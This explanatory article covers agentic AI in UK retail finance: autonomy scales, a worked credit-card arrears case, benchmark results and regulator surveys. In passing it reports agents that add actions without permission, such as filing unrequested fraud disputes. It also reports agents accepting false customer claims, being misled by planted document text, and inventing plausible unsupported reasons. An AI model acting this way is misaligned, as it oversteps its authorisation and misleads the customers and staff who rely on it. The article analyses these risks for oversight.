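# Agentic AI in retail finance: systems that gather data, apply rules and recommend with little human input

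## What makes a financial system agentic

Agentic AI in retail finance refers to AI systems that banks, lenders, insurers and advisers use to gather a customer's data, apply the firm's rules, and recommend or carry out an action with little human input. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps and using tools such as databases and payment systems. Retail finance covers accounts, payments, credit, mortgages, insurance, savings, pensions and advice for individuals and small businesses. It excludes wholesale markets, where institutions deal with one another.

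Much of the public thinking on the subject comes from the UK, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat their customers. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally answerable for their areas of a firm. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that the regulator plans to apply these existing rules to agents (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, The Star, 2025).

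Retail finance has used AI in underwriting, credit decisions and fraud detection for a decade or more, according to the FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* (2026). That paper invited comment and opened the Mills Review, an inquiry into how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The FCA's board commissioned the inquiry from Sheldon Mills, the executive responsible for the Consumer Duty. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), published in July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions and a survey of 5,026 UK consumers, and made seven recommendations. The FCA's board and executive may or may not adopt them, and Mills warns that his definitions are not a settled FCA position. He found the existing framework broadly sound and, as the law firm Freshfields (2026) points out, proposed neither AI-specific regulation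 nor wholesale reform.

### Four systems and one loan

Suppose a borrower applies for a loan that would cost her £250 a month. She takes home £2,400 a month and has £1,850 of committed spending, so she would have £300 left after the loan repayment. The lender has to establish whether she can afford the loan.

A fixed rule engine runs a calculation that somebody wrote in advance. In this case, the applicant's recorded income of £2,400, minus her committed spending and the new repayment, must leave at least £200. It does, so she passes. The same inputs always give the same answer, and an auditor can identify the rule that produced it. But the engine doesn't check whether £2,400 fairly represents her income unless somebody wrote that check too.

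A statistical credit score replaces the written rule with a pattern that a model has learned from past borrowers. In logistic regression, a common version, the model multiplies each fact about the applicant, such as missed payments or the share of her credit limits in use, by a weight. It adds the results and a constant to get a total, z, then converts z into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If z is −3, the probability is about 4.7%, and a lender with a cut-off of 6% would approve her. The score doesn't show whether she can afford the loan, because a borrower can repay every instalment by going without heating. Lenders therefore need an affordability check as well.

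A language model that drafts text helps with the paperwork around the decision. An underwriter can give it six months of bank statements to summarize, or ask it for a letter explaining a refusal. The model can handle requests that nobody programmed, but it can also write a plausible summary that is wrong. It only produces the text, and the underwriter decides what to do next.

An agent starts with a goal and access to tools: the credit file, the transaction feed, the affordability calculator and a way to message the applicant. Suppose it opens the transactions first and finds that £300 of last month's pay was overtime, which appears in only two of the past six months. It fetches older payslips, reruns the calculator on basic pay of £2,100, gets a surplus of zero and passes the application to an underwriter with a note about the overtime. The language model inside the agent chose to fetch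 the payslips after reading the transactions, without a pre-written rule for irregular overtime, and it might choose a different step on the next application.

The calculator is the same rule engine as before. An agent often sits on top of older systems and calls on them, so a lender can buy one without retiring anything. The difference is that the agent sets the order of work. This has a drawback, since language models, as Mills notes, may answer similar questions differently. That is tolerable in a draft but much harder to defend when a firm has to explain why it treated two customers differently.

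### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that no person performs a step, while autonomy means that the system chooses how to perform it. People confuse the two because agents tend to involve both, but a lender can easily have one without the other.

A lender whose rule engine already accepts and declines loans overnight has complete automation with no autonomy. If the lender replaces the engine with a machine-learning model, its decisions may get better or worse, but human involvement doesn't fall, because there was none. Mills uses the automatic assessment of loan applications to show that putting AI into a function firms had already automated leaves the human role unchanged, and so has limited effect on autonomy. The overtime example, by contrast, had some autonomy without complete automation, because the agent chose its own enquiries but a person still took the decision.

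*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from capability and from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. In the paper's example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy.

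By that definition, the overnight rule engine also starts to look highly autonomous, if it counts as an agent at all. This seems awkward for finance, where unattended software has moved money for decades. The number of people in a process shows how much the firm has delegated, but deciding whether the software is an agent also requires knowing who chose the steps.

### The autonomy spectrum

Engineers have long graded automation by level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. For retail finance, Mills uses a five-level scale from Feng and colleagues. Each level is named for the role left to the human, who may be a customer or a member of staff. The retail examples below are from Mills.

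| Level | Human's role | Who does what | Retail example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The person directs; the AI helps on demand | Summarising a product's terms |
| 2 | Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | Comparing savings products while the customer refines the search |
| 3 | Consultant | The AI leads; the person gives guidance | Building a plan to switch products and asking for the customer's preferences |
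| 4 | Approver | The AI acts; the person signs off key steps | Preparing an application or transfer for approval |
| 5 | Observer | The AI executes; the person monitors | Carrying out approved actions and logging them for review |

The names are easy to misread because a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, which appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), also includes a "consultant" and a "collaborator". In that scale, the words describe the AI and come in the opposite order.

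Mills also gave the person more control at two of the levels he borrowed. At level 3, the agent that Feng and colleagues describe plans and executes over long stretches and consults the person along the way. The person can comment and ask for changes but may be unable to take over. Mills's table of uses inside firms describes level 3 as "AI recommends, human decides", which gives the person much more control. The scales differ even more at level 5, where Feng and colleagues' observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, while Mills's observer sets the boundaries beforehand and steps in when the system strays outside them. A bank that reports a "level 5" system could mean either, so the number is of little use unless the bank also names the scale.

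Feng and colleagues' more important claim is that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a simple task.

In a hypothetical example, a bank has an agent review 40,000 credit-card accounts in arrears, which takes 90 minutes. For each account, the agent recommends no change, reduced payments, an interest freeze or referral to a specialist. If staff weigh each recommendation and then decide, they are consultants in Mills's looser sense. If the agent prepares the new payment plan and waits for a member of staff to authorise it, they are approvers. If it puts the plans into effect and staff watch the results, they are observers. All three arrangements could use the same model, data and analysis of each account.

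Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes, high-expertise work, and level 4 suits large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. The bank's arrears run fits neither description well, because it involves many decisions, but for a customer who is short of money the stakes are nearly as high as in level 1 work. Mills does not expect every use to move to a higher level, and thinks few parts of financial services will become entirely autonomous.

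### A contested word, and a test for it

Financial IT's *Defining Agentic AI* (2026) acknowledges that the term has no universally accepted definition. Alexander and Xiao (2026) make the same point in *An agentic bank?*, published in the trade publication Risk.net, and recommend treating claims of AI adoption with some scepticism. Mills writes that older rule-based workflows with little real autonomy are now labelled agentic, which the consultancy Thoughtworks, which he cites, calls "agentwashing".

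Sales material sometimes applies the word "agentic" to older kinds of automation. Salesforce's *Guide to Agentic AI in Banking* credits agentic AI with evaluating creditworthiness and automating approvals, which lenders were doing with a score and a cut-off long before language models were on the market. Deloitte describes a "smart overlay", in which a bank wraps an agent around an existing, well-defined process and keeps the logic of the old system. That may be a sensible first step, but the bank could also end up adding only a chat window to its rule engine and calling the result agentic in its annual report.

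The dispute over what counts as agentic affects surveys and regulation as well as marketing. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and FCA had deployed agents. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what each firm counted as an agent. Firms also have a regulatory reason to be careful, because the FCA published its expectations for agentic products in November 2026. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that firms must show they understand how much autonomy their systems have.

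Mills describes a genuine agent as a system that decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use, and when to ask a person. This description works well as a test. One practical way to apply it is to compare the logs of two cases that differ in a relevant way, such as an applicant with irregular overtime and one without. If the steps differ, the tester still needs to find out whether a programmer wrote that branch, because rule engines also branch, but only where someone has programmed them to.

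The criterion about asking a person needs some care, because a bank may require sign-off for every payment above £1,000, whatever the agent would have chosen. This control is sensible, but it doesn't show how agentic the software is. Feng and colleagues allow for it at level 4, where the user can list in advance the actions that need approval. Whether the system chooses its own approach and tools should probably count most.

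In TechRadar's *Banks are adding AI to a model that AI makes obsolete*, a software founder proposes a rival test. He also asks first whether the AI follows a fixed sequence or chooses its actions, but he adds questions about human review, records, permissions and monitoring. The added questions are good ones to ask of a bank, but they test how well an agent is run rather than whether a system is an agent. Using them as part of the definition would exclude poorly controlled agents, which a regulator would want to know about sooner than well-run ones.

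Two products show where Mills's test makes a difference. The first is Blue Buddy, an assistant at BBVA Peru that Global Finance's *AI In Finance* presents as true agentic AI. It searches product manuals, regulations and process documents and returns an answer in context. It may choose where to look, which would be some evidence that it is an agent. But the same description fits a fixed pipeline that always runs a search, passes the best passages to a language model and prints the reply. Nothing in the description involves choosing among different tools or deciding to stop and consult someone, and the person who asked still has to act on the answer. On this evidence, Blue Buddy is closer to the drafting model in the loan example than to the agent, and if it is an agent, it works at level 1.

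The second is a payment, described in Banking News' *Agentic Banking*. In June 2026 ING, Worldline and Mastercard completed a transaction in the Netherlands that an AI agent began, with the customer keeping final approval. Whether the system was agentic depends on what the software did before that approval. A standing order pays the rent every month without any approval, and nobody calls it an agent. If the customer asked for running shoes under €100 and the software compared shops, chose a pair and worked out how to pay, it was an agent. Software that only filled in the payment form for shoes she had already picked would be an automated checkout.

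## How an agent works through a single case

The bank with 40,000 credit-card accounts in arrears is invented, as are the customer, policy and sums below. Each account is a case, meaning one customer matter that needs an outcome. The whole batch is a run, because the same agent works through it in the same configuration. To finish in 90 minutes, the bank must process about seven cases a second, so it needs many copies of the agent working in parallel, and a single case can still take several minutes.

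One of the accounts belongs to Owen, a self-employed plasterer who owes £4,800 and has missed three payments. His minimum payment is £140 a month, of which about £90 is interest. He earned £10,800 over the past six months, with £2,900 in the best month, £800 in the worst and £1,400 in the latest. His essential spending, including what he sets aside for tax, comes to £1,720 a month. In the worst month his brother lent him £900 by bank transfer. Owen has uploaded some invoices and a short letter that mentions the loan.

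PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks* describes similar work on a loan file, where an agent collects missing documents, validates the information, looks for inconsistencies and prepares the file for final review. A rule engine could do most of this for a salaried customer. Owen's case is harder because somebody has to work out which payments into his account are income.

### Permissions and data

Ordinary code opens the case and gives the language model a list of tools and a written goal, such as recommending the outcome that the bank's arrears policy supports. The model writes a request, for example for six months of Owen's transactions. The code checks the request against the agent's permissions, runs it and returns the result as text, so the model never accesses the bank's database directly. The model then chooses its next request, and the loop continues until the model submits a recommendation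 or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

In this run the agent can read accounts and file a recommendation, but it can't change a payment plan. The bank should enforce that limit in code, because models sometimes do more than their task requires. *τ-knowledge*, a benchmark update from Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, reports that many models carry out the right actions and then add others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement. An agent without a messaging tool can't send Owen an offer that nobody approved. Limiting the agent's access is less effective against a badly written goal. If the bank tells the agent to reduce arrears, the agent may favour the plan that brings the account up to date fastest over one that Owen can keep up.

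The agent gathers data from the bank's own records, Owen's credit file, his uploads and his accounts at other banks. It reaches those outside accounts through open banking, a system that lets customers share their account data with other firms. The model decides which data to fetch and when it has enough, and code carries out each request.

Missing data can easily look like a valid result. Owen's customers pay into an account at another bank, and if his permission to share its data has lapsed, a poorly designed tool may return an empty list. The model could then treat him as having no income. Stale data causes similar trouble, since a credit file may not yet show a loan he took out last week. Code can catch much of this by returning an error instead of an empty list and by rejecting records past a certain age. But it can't check an account that is missing from its inputs. A model might detect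 regular transfers to an unknown account and prompt Owen to explain them, which is one of the better reasons for using an agent here.

The model can also stop searching too soon. Sierra found that the weakest agents searched once at the start and relied on those results, while the strongest searched again whenever the customer brought up something new.

### From documents to facts

The model next turns Owen's letter, invoices and transactions into a list of facts in a fixed format, with fields for monthly income, essential spending and other debts. Conventional code does this badly when people write in their own words. The brother's £900 appears in the transactions as a transfer from a named person, as a payment for plastering would. Only the letter shows that it was a loan, so the model has to match the transfer to what Owen wrote.

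If it does, Owen's income is £10,800 over six months, or £1,800 a month, which leaves £80 after essential spending. If it doesn't, his income appears to be £1,950 a month and he seems to have £230 left, nearly three times as much, because of the label on a single transaction.

The model could misread the file in many other ways, such as treating an unpaid invoice as money received or counting an invoice and its payment as separate sums. Code can check that every figure appears in a source document and that the months add up to the total, which should catch an invented number. These checks wouldn't catch the loan, because the £900 did arrive.

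The agent also needs to check what the customer says. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the benchmark in Sierra's update, describes an agent that correctly files a card dispute and learns from the system that the dispute is still under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved it and asks for the money, and many agents proceed without checking. Excessive trust of this kind accounted for about 4% of the failures in the study. Text in a customer's documents can also mislead an agent, by accident or by design.

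### Finding and applying the policy

A bank's policies may fill hundreds of documents, so the agent has to search them. The model writes the query, a search tool returns the closest passages, and the model picks out the ones that apply. Suppose that for irregular earners the bank's policy is to average the last six complete months and leave out one-off receipts. The result then determines the recommendation:

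| Monthly surplus | Recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| At least £140 (covers the minimum payment) | No change |
| At least £90 but under £140 (covers the interest) | Reduced payments |
| £0 or more but under £90 | Interest freeze |
| Below £0, or signs of serious illness or distress | Referral to a specialist |

Owen has £80 a month to spare, so he should get an interest freeze. If he paid that while interest continued, his debt would grow by about £10 a month, but with the interest frozen, he would clear it in five years. An agent that counted the loan as income would recommend no change, and Owen would probably keep missing payments.

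The agent can also apply the wrong policy to correct facts. If it retrieves the clause for salaried customers, which uses the latest month's pay, it will compare £1,400 with spending of £1,720 and send Owen to a specialist. Or it might find the right clause in a version of the policy that the bank replaced last year. Mills gives a misread policy term as an example of a model error that directly affects customers.

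Models still make such mistakes with long financial documents. In August 2026 the best model scored 73% on *CorpFin* (2026), a test of questions about long credit agreements from Vals AI, a firm that evaluates AI models. Policies can also depend on one another in ways that aren't clear from any single clause. In one task from Shi and colleagues, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to settle the dispute first, but many agents followed the order of the customer's requests.

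### When the model reads and a rule engine decides

The bank can let the model apply the policy or have it supply the facts to a rule engine, which makes the decision. The engine averages Owen's income, subtracts his spending and looks up the answer in the table.

This second design keeps the consistency and clear audit trail of a rule engine, and if the policy changes, a programmer edits one threshold. Mills sees potential in the broader family of systems that combine machine-learned models with rules or formal logic, because they may help firms demonstrate compliance. He warns, though, that they may be harder to build and less flexible.

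But the engine can't check whether its facts are right. If the model has labelled the brother's loan as income, the engine will correctly calculate a surplus of £230 and apply the first row of the table, but return the wrong recommendation. The audit trail may make the mistake harder to spot, because every step after the reading is sound.

The engine also cannot handle circumstances that its programmers left out. Suppose Owen had added in his letter that his main customer had just gone out of business. His last six months would then be a poor guide to the next six, but the engine would still calculate £80. The bank could add a field for expected changes in income, but the model would have to decide what to put in it, which would again leave much of the judgement to the model.

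This is still probably the better design where a policy is precise enough to program. It confines most of the uncertainty to a list of facts that a person can check against the documents, but the bank still has to make sure someone checks them.

### The reasons and the hand-over

The recommendation needs an explanation. A good one might be that Owen's average earnings of £1,800 leave him £80 after essential spending, which doesn't cover his monthly interest of £90. Anyone with the file can check each figure.

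A language model could just as easily add that his income should recover in spring, when building work picks up. Nothing in the file supports that, though it sounds like something an experienced lender would say. Mills notes that such output can be convincing enough to use without being correct, and that a firm may be unable to show why anyone should rely on it. The bank could have code fill in a standard explanation from the rule engine's results. That would make invented claims less likely, but the explanation couldn't cover the £900. Alternatively, the bank could make the model cite a record for every statement. Code can easily confirm that the record exists, but checking that it supports the statement is harder. A later section discusses whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer.

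The last step is to decide whether a person should review the case. Fixed rules can send a case to staff if data is missing, if two sources conflict or if the surplus is within, say, £15 of a boundary in the table. Owen's surplus of £80 is £10 below the boundary for reduced payments, so a member of staff would review his case. If the agent had counted the loan as income, his surplus would be £230, well outside that margin, and the case would not be flagged. The boundary rule relies on the same facts as the recommendation, so it can miss cases where those facts are wrong.

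The model can also escalate a case when no rule requires it, for instance when a letter suggests distress in words the rules don't list. This is a useful addition to the fixed rules, but it only works if the model detects the signs. Mills expects firms to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls where an action materially affects the customer. In this run, Owen's account doesn't change until the bank puts the filed recommendation into effect.

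### How small errors add up

Suppose a case takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, the agent would get all ten right in about 90% of cases (0.99^10). Across 40,000 accounts, about 3,800 cases would have at least one error. At 95% accuracy per step, only about 60% of cases would be free of errors. For 99% of cases to be free of errors, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

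The errors in a real case are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that misses the loan will carry the wrong income into every later step. *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, another firm that evaluates AI models, gives a rough idea of how common this is. The firm gave models 80 quantitative questions about real spreadsheets and documents, then classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models. In 57% of them, the model had settled early on a wrong source or interpretation and stuck to it.

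Dependence of this kind can lower the share of cases with an error, because when errors cluster in the same cases, more of the others are error-free. With a 1% error rate at each of ten steps, that share could be as low as 1%, if the same cases went wrong every time, or as high as 10%, if no case went wrong twice. If errors at each step were independent, it would be 9.6%, close to the maximum. Errors shared by many cases raise a different problem, which a later section covers.

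Some errors don't change the outcome. If the agent misread a month's earnings of £2,150 as £2,105, Owen's surplus would fall to £72.50 and he would still get the freeze. The £900 matters because it moves him across two boundaries. To know how many customers its agent would harm, a bank therefore has to measure wrong outcomes, because it can't work them out from the error rate of each step.

### Getting the same case right every time

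An agent that handles Owen's case correctly today may fail on the same file tomorrow. Researchers measure this consistency with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k independent attempts at a task. If it succeeds on one attempt with probability p, it succeeds on all k with probability p^k. A benchmark averages that figure over its tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is much more lenient because it requires only one success in k attempts.

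Two agents can both average 60% on a single attempt but differ in how consistently they solve each task. One that always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^5 of 60%, while one with a 60% chance on every task has a pass^5 of about 8%.

Real models fall between these extremes. In the Artificial Analysis test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 64% of its attempts right. It solved 81% of the tasks at least once but only 41% on all five attempts. If its chance of success had been 64% on every task, it would have solved about 99% at least once and about 11% every time. Claude Opus 5 also got 64% of its attempts right, but it solved 54% of the tasks every time, the best result in the test.

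Gemini was therefore erratic on 40% of the tasks and failed another 19% on every attempt. A bank could detect much of the erratic behaviour by running each case twice and sending it to staff if the results differ. This would be less effective for tasks the model always fails, since both runs can give the same wrong answer. Consistency matters even if the bank runs each case only once, because two customers with the same finances should get the same treatment.

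### Results on customer-service benchmarks

The best-known tests of agents that follow a company's policy belong to the τ-bench (tau-bench) family. Sierra launched the first in June 2024 with 165 tasks, 115 in an online shop and 50 at an airline, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*. An agent talks to a simulated customer, played by another language model, and uses tools to look up and change records. The agent passes if the database ends up in the correct state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the failures seen in such tasks, including giving wrong information, breaking policy and misunderstanding requests.

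The 2025 version, τ²-bench, added 114 telecoms tasks in which the customer can also use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025). Some of the early scores are doubtful because 24 of the 50 original airline tasks had known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, according to the Princeton leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*. Sierra's current release, *τ³-Bench*, includes corrections to the older tasks. Sierra reports that leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the shop, airline and telecoms tasks on the first attempt.

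Banking has proved harder. The family's newest domain, τ-Banking, has 97 tasks and a library of 698 documents about a fictional bank's products and procedures. The agent has to find the rules in the library, along with many of the tools it needs. An average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls, though some take 33. In one task, a customer who has lost her wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and her transaction history require it to cancel the card instead. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that most real deployments are like this, because a company's internal rules were not in the model's training data.

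When Shi and colleagues published the benchmark in March 2026, the best agent passed 25.5% of the tasks on one attempt, and none passed more than 13.4% on all four attempts. When the researchers gave the models exactly the documents each task required, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so finding the policy was just part of the difficulty. When they gave the models the entire library instead, the best score was about 12%. The largest category of failure they highlight, at about 23%, was inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions. Another 14.5% involved products and policies that affect one another, as when agents chose a savings account for its promotional bonus although another account paid more overall.

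The best published score has since doubled in nine months, though the best model still fails almost half the tasks. In Sierra's later update, GPT-5.5 ranked first, with 37.4% on one attempt and 20.6% on all four. By December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, so some of the difference from Sierra's figures may come from the set-up.

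These figures are evidence that capable models still struggle to apply unfamiliar policies, even when given the right pages, but they don't predict how many of the 40,000 arrears recommendations would be wrong. τ-Banking covers many kinds of request and involves a live conversation, while the arrears agent has one narrow job that the bank can prepare it for. The scoring is also strict, since any mistake that leaves the database in the wrong state fails the whole task. On the other hand, the simulated customers are simpler than real ones, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

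### Results on financial analysis

The Finance Agent benchmark instead tests how well agents research the filings of US public companies. It is less relevant to Owen, but it does test whether an agent can find figures in long documents and calculate with them. The best model in the original paper, *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), scored 46.8%. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 64.4% on the 337 private test questions in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* (2026).

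Vals AI then released a harder version of the test, *Finance Agent v2* (2026). It has 927 questions, and the published scores come from the 450 that are private. Claude Opus 4.7 scores only 51.5%. Three language models grade each answer against a list of weighted checks. An answer scores zero if it lacks a fact or number marked as a "dealbreaker", but it can lose a few marks on other checks and still get partial credit.

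At the end of October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led v2 with a score of 65.4%, which fell to 55.8% if an answer had to pass every check. Scores varied widely by type of work. The best score on general quantitative questions, which involve extracting reported figures and calculating with them, was 82%, while no model reached 35% on financial modelling. Vals AI has since replaced v2 with v2.1.

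## What firms and customers use agents for, and how much the agents decide

UK financial firms mostly use agents to help staff make decisions, and few let an agent decide what happens to a customer. The best evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the survey cited earlier, which found that 80% of firms had deployed agents. The Bank and the FCA heard from 196 firms, 86% of which used AI, but only the 105 that completed the full survey answered the detailed questions on agents.

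DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) breaks the answers down by how much the agents are allowed to do. The percentages overlap because a firm can have several kinds of agent. The last column converts them into approximate numbers of firms, assuming each percentage is a share of the 105.

| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Number of firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support a decision | 80% | 84 |
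| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing a person's approval for some actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

Press coverage has concentrated on the 2%, or about two firms, but this isn't the share of firms whose agents act without a person. An agent that acts within preset rules may need nobody's approval, even though it has little autonomy. The 46% could therefore include many agents that act alone on narrow tasks, but the published categories don't show how many.

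Productivity and coding agents were the most common types. About 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including those that planned to within a year. For each of the most sensitive jobs, such as making payments, executing trades or approving customer outcomes, no more than 9% of firms used agents or planned to. The bank in the arrears example belongs with the 80% if its staff decide each of the 40,000 cases, and with the 9% if the agent's payment plans take effect without a staff decision.

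Legal 500 points out that the survey describes the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The 105 firms that completed the long version may also be unusually interested in AI. If none of the other 91 had an agent, the share with agents would fall from 80% to 43%. That is unlikely, but the share across all 196 firms could be well below 80%.

The number of firms using agents is also a poor measure of how many customers agents affect, because a single agent at a large bank could handle more cases than the agents of 50 small firms combined. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material.

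In the regulators' previous survey, 55% of all AI use cases involved automated decision-making, according to the summary in Lewis Silkin (2024). That figure is a share of use cases rather than firms, and it covers every type of AI, including older kinds such as credit scoring, so it isn't comparable with the 2% or the 46%. It does suggest that many automated decisions in UK finance don't involve agents.

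### Why the surveys disagree

A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive (2026). That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% with broad autonomy in the UK survey. The gap is probably mostly due to the UK figure counting only broad autonomy. An agent that can update a customer's address without asking has some autonomy, but not broad autonomy.

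Two Hong Kong surveys carried out in the same year also differ on how many firms use agentic AI. The securities regulator found that 30% of firms used it and another 25% were piloting it (HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！*, 2026). A research centre at the city's Academy of Finance found that 13% used it and 56% planned to (HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*, 2026). The regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and 78 of their licensed companies, which may explain much of the difference. Some of their agents also help with trading, which is outside retail finance.

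Using a global survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), Mills estimates that 81% of firms are adopting AI at some level and 40% have reached the more advanced stages. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, more than half of firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21% had gone beyond a pilot. Burges Salmon thinks the 21% are probably mostly fintechs with products built for narrow, repeatable tasks.

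Firms' ratings of their own progress may be unreliable. In the same survey, 53% of industry respondents spent less than $100,000 a year on AI but still reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI. CCAF suggests that ready-made products have made these tools easier to adopt, which is plausible, but a small firm might also call itself mature after buying a few subscriptions to an AI assistant. CCAF's figures are better evidence of which uses are popular than of how much firms have delegated to agents.

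### What agents do inside firms

According to Mills, most early AI systems in retail finance left people as operators or collaborators on the five-level scale. The examples below, from his report, illustrate more autonomous uses that firms might adopt. They aren't evidence that any firm has deployed them.

| Function | What the AI does | Level | Where a person acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small-business lending | Recommends a lending decision | 3 | Underwriters guide edge cases |
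| Suspected money laundering | Investigates and drafts a report | 4 | An analyst approves the filing |
| Software development | Writes and tests code | 4 | An engineer approves each release |
| Customer service | Resolves a request from start to finish | 5 | Staff review quality and complaints |

**Customer service** is the most common use of AI that customers can see. In CCAF's survey, 74% of firms had at least piloted AI for customer support. Many of those systems may be chatbots or tools that suggest replies to staff during a call, which is level 1 work. The UK figure of 16% for automated communications is a better guide to agent use. Mills reports that some firms have more advanced chatbots and are exploring AI for voice calls.

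A person often joins these conversations only after the software flags the customer. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a firm whose chatbot uses a live list of signs of vulnerability to flag customers who may need a human adviser. The FCA considers this good practice, but the adviser depends on the chatbot to detect the signs.

In December 2025, the British banks NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA as they prepared trials of agents for retail customers, according to The Star. Until then, banks had mainly used such systems in the back office. Rusu expected consumer products to arrive "in earnest" early in 2026, but customer-facing agents were still much less common than internal ones in the October survey.

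**Complaints** combine routine work with difficult judgements. An agent could collect the correspondence, build a timeline, compare the firm's conduct with its policy and draft a reply. In Mills's terms, a complaint handler who then decides the outcome is a consultant, while one who signs off a decision the agent has prepared is an approver. Mills expects complex investigations to keep some form of human approval, review or escalation.

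Customers also use AI to write complaints. Mills found that this makes some complaints clearer and better organised, but that others include irrelevant legal arguments, which put extra strain on firms and on the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between them and their customers. An agent that saves staff time on each complaint may not reduce their total workload if AI also makes complaints easier to write.

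In lending, it can be hard to tell who decides. Mills puts small-business lending at level 3, where the AI recommends and a person decides, but in his example underwriters guide only the edge cases. If they don't look at the other applications, the agent in effect decides the ordinary loans, and level 3 is the wrong label. A bank that describes its lending agent as advisory should therefore be able to say how many applications its underwriters open.

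In consumer credit, Mills expects AI to automate more of the affordability checks and document handling. A mortgage agent could similarly process payslips, bank statements and valuations, leaving the final decision to an underwriter. He also notes that AI remains prominent in credit risk modelling, but this includes the statistical scores that lenders have used for years, so it is little evidence of how they use agents.

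In **insurance claims**, agents are suited to triage, the sorting stage. An agent can read the claim, compare it with the policy, ask for missing photographs and fast-track straightforward cases. Mills lists triage and guidance for claimants among the likely effects of AI on insurance by 2030, but he counts the decision to pay among the consequential decisions where testing and monitoring are most important. An insurer could reasonably let an agent approve a small, clear claim, since the main risk is an overpayment, whereas a wrong refusal can leave a customer without money for urgent repairs.

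**Money-laundering checks** produce large numbers of alerts, and investigating them is mostly reading. An investigator compares an unusual payment with what the bank knows about the customer and decides whether the payment has an innocent explanation. If the suspicion remains, the bank files a suspicious-activity report with the authorities.

Mills describes this work at every level of the scale. At the lower levels, an analyst might ask the AI to summarise a customer's file, then work with the AI to build the case. At level 3, the AI sorts the alerts and proposes which to escalate. At level 4, it investigates and drafts the report for an analyst to approve. At level 5, it adapts its own detection methods while people watch for drift, a change in performance over time.

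At level 4, the analyst who approves reports can catch a badly reasoned one, but not an alert the agent wrongly closed, because no report reaches the analyst in that case. To have a person catch both kinds of error, a bank has to send some of the closed alerts to staff as well.

In Hong Kong, the use of agents to check new customers, monitor transactions and detect fraud is still mostly at the planning stage. More than 70% of institutions in the Academy of Finance survey were interested in exploring it over the next three to five years. techUK reports faster progress in Britain in *Agents of Change* (2026). It cites agents that detect fraud in live contact centres, and says the deployments it documents are production systems with measurable results. As a trade body for technology companies, techUK has an interest in showing that the products work.

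Mills says autonomy has already gone further in areas such as software development, where coding agents can let developers act as consultants or approvers. This makes sense because developers can test code before releasing it and can often reverse a bad change. It's much harder to test in advance whether a struggling borrower will keep up with a payment plan.

Some firms told Mills that they had moved from single agents to systems in which several agents share a task. So far these systems run across internal processes. The agents can check each other's work, although a mistake in a shared document could mislead all of them.

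### The evidence on returns

In a Lloyds survey of more than 100 senior leaders at UK financial institutions, 59% said AI had improved productivity, up from 32% in 2024, according to FF News' *UK Financial Institutions Double Down on AI as Productivity Surges* (2026). Firms in the regulators' survey also ranked efficiency, automation and productivity as the biggest current benefits of AI.

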